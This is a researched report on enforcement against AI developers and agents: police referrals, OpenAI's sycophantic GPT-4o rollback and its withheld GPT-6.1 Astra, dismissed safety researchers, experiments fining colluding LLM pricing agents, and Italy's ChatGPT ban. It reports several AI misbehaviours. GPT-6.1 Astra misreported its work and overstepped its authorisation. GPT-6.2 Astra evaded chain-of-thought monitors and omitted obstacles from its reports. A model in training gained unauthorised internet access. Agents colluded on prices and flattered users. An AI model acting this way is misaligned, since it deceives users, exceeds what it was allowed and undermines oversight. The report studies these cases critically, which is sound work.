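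The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The RCMP says every company it asked for information has complied. Sharma has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies more clearly accountable.

The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies, and pointed to a digital safety bill, C-34. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to reduce the risk of harmful chatbot content and to have protocols for crises involving violence or self-harm. The bill had not become law by late September. These duties would make companies answerable for how their chatbots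 behave, but they do not set the level of suspicion at which a company should call the police.

### The case for a lower threshold

A company that reads only the chats has to guess whether the user has a weapon, a history of threats or any real intention of acting, but the police can often check. A report can therefore be useful even when the company thinks an attack is unlikely, provided the police look into it carefully.

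The old test required the danger to be imminent as well as credible, and in June 2025 the shooting was still eight months away. Imminent danger is a good reason to send officers to a house immediately, but a credible plan with no date leaves time for a gentler response, such as a visit from a mental health worker. A strict imminence test rules out a report at the stage when the authorities have the most options.

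Opponents of a lower threshold for reporting users to the police doubt that companies can tell who is dangerous. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez argues that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat shows up only in patterns across several sessions. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes objects that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. People who fear being reported may also stop talking to chatbots about their mental health, including some who would have been talked out of violence.

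Therapists in many places have a legal duty to warn potential victims, but this may not be a good model for AI companies. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma points out that therapists have licences, training in assessing threats and strict professional standards. She also worries that monitoring tools would flag members of minority groups more often because of biases in the training data.

A mistaken report to the police can do serious harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI cites as evidence that its referrals help. A Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and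 his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise it led to the detention of an innocent man.

### An illustrative calculation

Serious attacks are so rare that even an accurate system will report mostly innocent people. Let b be the share of users who are planning an attack, s the share of those users whom the company reports, and f the share of all other users whom it reports by mistake. The share of reports that concern a real plan is then

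P = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. An automated system flags 90 of the 100, along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then decide which of the flagged users to report.

| Rule for reporting | Real plans reported | Real plans missed | False alarms | Reports that concern a real plan |
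|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review | 54 | 46 | 500 | 1 in 10 |
| Looser review | 81 | 19 | 5,000 | 1 in 63 |
| Every flagged user | 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,112 |

Switching from strict to looser review catches 27 more real plans but produces 4,500 more false alarms, or about 167 for each extra plan. Reporting every flagged user would catch only nine more plans, with more than 10,000 false alarms for each. So a somewhat lower threshold could be worthwhile even if reporting every flagged user isn't. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, likewise thinks that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police and threaten privacy.

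Whether 167 false alarms are too many depends on what the police do next. Suppose they stop one in ten of the plans reported. There would then be about 1,670 false alarms for each attack prevented. If a false alarm means a short conversation on the doorstep, many people would accept that number to prevent a school shooting. If every false alarm led to 54 days in custody, innocent people would spend a total of almost 250 years in custody for each attack prevented.

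A company can't sensibly choose its threshold for reporting users without knowing how the police will respond, and OpenAI reports users to police forces that work very differently. OpenAI's direct contact with the RCMP could help if the two agree that an uncertain report should lead first to a check of police records or a welfare visit.

### Measures short of a police report

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced some milder measures. It said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause an account after several such chats. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company already alerts parents who have linked their accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Together with bans and police reports, these measures resemble the enforcement pyramid that Ayres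 and Braithwaite proposed for regulators. But a user who learns what triggers a pause can rephrase the request or open another account, while a company usually can't evade a warning letter in such ways.

Child sexual abuse material is much easier for companies to decide to report than a violent chat. US law requires them to report such material when they become aware of it, and matching files against known images requires hardly any judgement about what the user intends. Reviewers of a violent chat have no list of known plots to compare it with. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, 12,614 of which came from matching files against known images.

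OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that it did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the number compared with earlier quarters. Users can appeal to OpenAI against a ban, but OpenAI can't withdraw a report once the police have it, which makes outside checks on its threshold for reporting users more important. Bruno argues that the public can't tell whether a private threshold works if nobody can examine it. TechCentral.ie reports that some people want an independent body to set the reporting rules and assess threats.

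OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include. It would be especially useful to know how many referrals led the police to a real plan, and how many users whom OpenAI banned without a referral later committed violence. The second figure is hard to count because OpenAI usually cannot know what a banned user does next unless the police or the press identify an attacker.

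## Developers and their own models: the GPT-4o rollback and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

When the model is at fault rather than the user, closing accounts does not help. The developer has to change the model, replace it or withhold it from customers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the results of its own tests.

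### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users and outside experts had also noticed, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

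Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the harm but didn't fix the cause, which lay in the model's training. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was fully in use for about four days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

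OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked good individually had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

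An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

Training favours the flattering answer over the frank one once the weight w is above 2/7, or about 29%, so it does at a weight of 40% but not at 20%.

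### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update offline with fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. It had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

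The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the training change had trained the model to win. The good result was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked.

Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The metrics looked good, and OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A week's delay to look into the misgivings would have done little harm, so even weak evidence could have justified one. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

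On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, hallucination and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement, and even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The case led OpenAI to change its launch rules as well as the model, though it can reverse the rule changes.

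### What the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found

OpenAI announced the cancellation on 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which carries the Reuters report. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal story, adds that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

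GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. If a user asks an agent to book a flight and the airline rejects the user's card, a lazy agent gives up, while one that exceeds its scope finds another card number in the user's email and pays with that. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, and training that makes a model more persistent may also make it more likely to overstep.

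Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user, but did not put a number on the bar (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had been more specific when it launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes in one internal test of computer use had fallen from 18.8% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. The press reports contain no such figure for GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell how far short of the bar it fell.

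Jain presented the cancellation as the company's decision and did not say who made it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. If OpenAI followed that procedure here, executives who are also responsible for the company's revenue made the final decision.

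### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, though it treated full safety cases as something to work towards.

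OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains the company's safeguards from training to release. In the post, OpenAI says its safety case process requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and slows releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The post also describes an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to gain limited internet access. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, Mint reports, and for 11 days OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

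GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safety testing. It performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment during internal training and testing, and restricted access to the more permissive versions.

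Not mentioning obstacles looks like a milder form of the dishonesty that partly led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed most of the problem, or it may have accepted what remained because monitoring of the model had improved. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show which, because it leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra.

thezvi thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since newer models face harder challenges and tests of them become more misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* partly answers this. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The scores therefore seem useful for comparing models, but less useful for predicting how often a particular model will misbehave.

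### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test the sycophantic GPT-4o by describing a terrible business plan to it, then publish the reply. Customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't repeat OpenAI's tests. Stopping a model before release spares users the harm, but it leaves nearly all the evidence with the developer. Outsiders would also have no list of the models that failed a test and that developers released anyway, which are the more worrying cases.

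On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study AI systems. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns only from talking to employees.

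Transluce's work relates most closely to the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

thezvi's main criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Their access also falls well short of what employees have, which is what Sam Altman had pledged in September. The agreements could still show whether the tests are any good, and for GPT-4o that was where the process first went wrong.

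### When the enforcer loses the revenue

The threshold formula from the first section shows how a developer's interests can distort its decision. With the values used there, a loss of 10 from a needless delay and a harm of 90, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 10%. But if the company would bear only 30 of the 90, through lost customers and lawsuits, its own threshold is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. When the risk is between 10% and 25%, a company that considers only its own losses will release a model that it should hold back.

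Competition can make it harder for a developer to delay a release. AiNews quotes a clause, added to OpenAI's framework in April 2025, that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised rigorous checks before any such change, but a rival's carelessness could still lead it to weaken its own standard.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI gave up a more capable product just before an event where it has often launched new ones, and no regulator had ordered it to. But caution can also serve a company's commercial interests, since an agent that misreports its work and oversteps its instructions may drive customers away. OpenAI was also already under political pressure. Earlier in September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked the company why it released GPT-6 Astra knowing it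 was harder to monitor. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, told Tom's Hardware that many AI companies' views on safety are sincere, but that commercial interests matter too. One cancelled release can't show how OpenAI would decide if a delay threatened its survival.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff can act as a check on a developer's decisions because they see evidence that outsiders don't. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

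OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their chats with the outside researcher to disappear.

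The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and each describes a different spoken one. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* collects their statements. Korbak was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, but he says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes. In a joint letter, they said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

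Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a leak or an ordinary habit of privacy, and they may have destroyed the evidence that would settle the question. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping the details private, but Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished staff for raising concerns would also have strong reasons not to admit it.

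The underlying dispute is about which evidence may leave the company and who may take it out. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs from competitors. Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its staff should share with METR, although it has promised METR's people access much like an employee's. But a model's design can also be safety evidence. Understanding AI explains that a recent change lets OpenAI's models do more thinking before they write each piece of their chain of thought, which may leave monitors less to read. An assessor who doesn't know about this change may trust the monitoring too much.

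OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep outside assessors inside the company, preserve the ability to monitor models and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be a more useful sign of agreement than the statement. Employees who can't tell what is allowed will probably say less, whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight exists.

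### The case for leaving it to the developer

The best argument for letting developers police their own models is that they see the evidence first and need nobody's permission to act. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the day it recognised the problem and had replaced the model about two days later. Under the AI Act's general timetable for serious incidents, a regulator could take up to 22 days, and flattery might not count as a serious incident. A regulator would also have struggled to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, since it would have needed to know about the test results and then prove that they amounted to a breach of some rule.

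This is a strong argument for letting the developer stop a model, but a much weaker one for letting the developer alone decide when to release one. A faulty model in use does more harm every hour, while a model that nobody outside the company has used can usually wait a week for an independent assessor to read the test results. An assessor of GPT-4o would have found good test scores, no test for sycophancy, and several experts who thought something was wrong.

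## Penalties for AI agents: an experiment in a simulated market

Fines and bans usually apply to companies or people, but they could also apply to an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts on someone's behalf, for example by setting a firm's output. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether fines and suspensions would stop such agents from colluding in a simulated market.

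### Why the firms gain by colluding

In a Cournot market, a standard model in economics, firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms make the same product for $40 a unit, and the price is 100 − Q/2, where Q is their total output. If each firm chooses its best output given what the other makes, both produce 40 units. The price is then $60 and each firm earns $800 a round. If both cut output to 30 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900. But each firm has an incentive to break this arrangement, because it would earn about $1,013 by raising its output to 45 while its rival stayed at 30.

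Each firm in the experiment could make the same two products, one for $40 a unit and the other for $50. Demand was the same for both products. When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, for a profit of $1,444. If each firm gives up the product that costs it more to make, it can sell 60 units of the other at $70 and earn $1,800. Economists call this market division. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had found that language models drifted into market division even though nobody told them to collude and they could not message each other.

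### Three sets of rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same set-up with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two. The agents saw recent prices, quantities and profits, kept notes between rounds, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions.

One condition had no governance. In another, the prompt included a prohibition on collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices. It also included a warning that someone might monitor the agents' decisions, but agents that broke the prohibition faced no consequences.

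In the last condition, the researchers published a rulebook that software can read. It lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined, suspended or recently rehabilitated), the permitted moves between them, and the evidence and penalty that go with each move. One rule requires every firm to choose its quantities independently. If a detector finds evidence of collusion in the market records, the firm moves from active to warned.

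A separate program enforces the rulebook and can take only the actions the rulebook lists. It logs every decision together with a digital fingerprint of the rules, so an auditor can check which version applied and whether the program followed it. Each round, each agent receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

### From market records to a fine, and back

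The detector contains no language model. It compares the market records with fixed thresholds and looks for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' output staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It measures dominance with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index,

HHI = s₁² + s₂²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the firms' shares of a product's output. In the example, competition gives shares of 64% and 36% and an HHI of 0.54, while complete market division gives an HHI of 1.

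The program first issues a warning, with no fine. If the pattern continues, it fines the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75% and then 100% for repeated breaches, with a minimum fine of $200. It can suspend a firm, which then produces nothing, only after a longer run of coordinated behaviour. Over the 90 markets, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the run of evidence was too short.

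In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round, and a 35% fine would cost the firm $630. By the deterrence formula from the first section, dividing the market stops being profitable once the chance of a fine in any round is above 56%. With a 100% fine, the threshold falls to 20%.

Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time. A fined firm earns a credit after two clean rounds in a row and can use it to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while the HHI is above 0.65, which happens when one firm makes more than about 77% of a product. The rulebook doesn't allow appeals, so a firm can't argue that the detector was wrong.

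The detector could well be wrong. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that collusion depends on how firms would react if one of them stopped cooperating, which prices alone can't show. Market shares can't show this either, since a firm may specialise because it makes one product more cheaply. Prices and market shares are enough evidence for a warning that costs the firm nothing, but rather weak evidence for taking all of its profit.

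Reading the agents' reasoning may be no better at detecting collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers altered a small DeepSeek model's internal activations and moved its pricing from nearly competitive to strongly collusive. Across that whole range, an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34%.

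### How often severe collusion occurred

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each market from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Complete market division counts as severe.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
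| Average total profit per market | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rulebook lowered the average grade in all six pairings of models, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. The experiment shows that agents stopped dividing the market, but it does not show that customers paid less. The grades use the same measures of dominance and specialisation as the detector, and the notices included advice to "diversify across commodities". Two firms could follow that advice and still overcharge. If each made 30 units of both products, the price would be $70 and each would earn $1,500, more than under competition, yet the market would get a grade of 0. The detector might flag their identical outputs, but this would not affect the grade.

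The profit figures don't settle this either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* states that profits in the Cournot experiment stayed above competitive levels. The published "profit excess" of about 22 seems to support this, but it is what one would get by comparing profit from a whole run with the $2,889 that two competing firms earn together in a single round. One published notice is from round 25. If every run lasted at least that long, the firms under the rulebook together earned at most about $2,670 a round, less than under competition. Fines may account for the shortfall, since they reduce profits without reducing prices.

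### Why the written prohibition did so little

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a prohibition without consequences does not bind agents that are trying to maximise profit. That is plausible, but the prohibition had other weaknesses. It instructed agents to choose the quantities that maximised their own firm's profit, which could lead an agent to specialise in its cheaper product without considering its rival. It also never informed an agent that it was currently in breach, whereas the notices did and explained what to do about it.

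The prohibition's effect also depended on the model. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

In some other experiments, a written ban has worked. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* used a market in which two firms set prices and the competitive price was $1.47. When the researchers told the small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion, its average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 and its profits fell, so it seems to have become worse at the task rather than more competitive. GPT-5.4 lowered its price from $1.55 to $1.47 when given the same instruction. A ban may therefore fail because a model can't work out how to comply, and a more capable model may not have that problem.

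### Does the fine deter, or only the message?

A language model has no money of its own, so a fine reaches it only as text in its prompt. The agent may work out that dividing the market is no longer profitable, or the notice may simply work as a better instruction, in which case a fake fine would be just as effective. The Cournot experiment can't separate these explanations, because the agents under the rulebook received fines, warnings and advice together. According to one firm's notice in round 25, the program was taking 100% of the firm's profits, but the most recent penalty listed was from round 11. If that firm behaved differently between those rounds, the text may have been the reason.

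*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested penalties on pairs of AI agents that checked each other's work on computer code. A rule forbade the agents to approve work without seeing the complete log. The log never fit into their short messages, so the rule always required them to reject. But they earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and the work was usually good enough that approving it earned the points. Once a pair had begun to approve each other's work, Cahyono deducted 10 points for each improper approval, either without explanation or with an audit message that named the broken rule.

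| Rounds in which both agents broke the rule | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any of the models. The message accounted for most of the change in GPT-6-Luna's behavior, while the other two models mostly kept breaking the rule. In another test, Cahyono stopped rewarding the agents for breaking the rule together and told them so, but they still did it in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds.

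These results count against the idea that the agents simply calculate their payoffs, but they don't show that fines are useless. An agent that loses points without explanation may not know what to change, and people would have the same difficulty. The 10-point penalty was also small, since it only cancels the reward for correctly approving good work. Cahyono did not try the audit message without a penalty, which would have shown whether the penalty added anything to the message's effect.

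Other experiments suggest that financial penalties can affect how AI agents set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a written warning reduced overpricing by DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not end it. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller that priced at random lowered prices even further without any penalty.

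In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, by contrast, a language model acting as a "Warden" set the fines, which had small and inconsistent effects. The Warden was instructed to fine as little as possible and took only about 3% to 5% of profits, which a firm could easily treat as a cost of doing business.

Researchers could settle the question in the Cournot market by running it with fines but no notices, with notices but no fines, and with both, and by varying the size of the fine. If agents respond to incentives, collusion should drop sharply once the expected fine exceeds the gain from colluding, but the amount should matter much less if they respond to the text.

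### Other sanctions on agents

Experiments outside price-fixing give little reason to expect that punishment works on agents as it does on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game where players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish those who give little. Punishment sustains cooperation among people in this game, but it slightly reduced the agents' contributions.

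*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) adapted the Cournot study's rulebook to a barter market of 18 agents and compared it with seven other conditions. The most successful was mediation, in which a neutral program carries out trades for agents that choose to use it. This prevents an agent from taking the goods and delivering nothing, so there are fewer violations to punish.

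*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists two kinds of sanction besides deducting points: taking away an agent's tools, memory or communication channels, and excluding it from the market. Both limit what the agent can do even if losing money doesn't change its behaviour, so they also work as overrides. But an operator can start a new copy of an excluded agent under another name. The operator has to pay any fine in real money, because it keeps the profits and can change or replace the agent.

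Even the effect of direct intervention depends on the model. Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that vetoing prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded best to a request to revise its price. GPT-5.4 mini kept prices too high under every intervention they tried. An operator would therefore need to retest a penalty scheme whenever it changed models.

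### Learning to avoid the detector

An agent can also reduce its fines by avoiding detection, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Current models may not be very good at it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace whose reputation penalty tolerates a small rate of complaints. A language model instructed to lie just within that margin lied far too often and lost its reputation. A liar that calculated perfectly would have escaped the penalty, and the harm it could do grew about fivefold when the rate of false complaints quadrupled.

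The agents in the Cournot experiment could adapt only through their notes and the market history. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models on the penalties. This training would reward anything that lowers the fines, including collusion that the detector misses. Developers would need to keep at least one measure, such as the prices customers pay, out of both the detector and the training.

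## Italy and ChatGPT: an emergency ban, a fine and a court's review

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT there for four weeks. The authority later fined the company €15 million. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The authority, known as Garante Privacy or the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The GDPR applies to chatbots because they store what users type and because their developers train them on text about real people, most of whom have never used the product.

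### The order of 30 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry, according to its later decision on the fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

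Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president signed an emergency order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or for good. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list its four findings:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
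- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante's public statement, carried in AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), mentioned the data leak, but none of the four findings was about the leak.

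The authority based its findings on press coverage and its own check. This was enough for the finding on age, since anyone could see that the sign-up process did not ask for users' ages. The evidence was weaker for the finding on legal basis, which depends partly on a company's internal documents. OpenAI later said it had started documenting its legal basis in January and finished a first draft on 24 February.

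The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company then had 20 days to respond. The president acted alone, which the Garante's rules allow when a matter is too urgent to wait for the board. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. The board ratified this order on 8 April, after meeting OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April.

### Nine conditions and 28 days

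On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI met the first seven of the nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

| Condition | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the use of data for training, to non-users as well | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| 2. Let anyone object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added an online form for people in Europe |
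| 3. Correct false personal information, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email while it continued to research correction |
| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up and to returning users | 30 April | Added links and a pop-up window |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
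| 6. Let users keep their chats out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users' ages and exclude minors | 30 April | Blocked under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent |
| 8. Plan and introduce age verification | 31 May for the plan, 30 September for its use | Hired Yoti, an outside company, to verify ages |
| 9. Run a public information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

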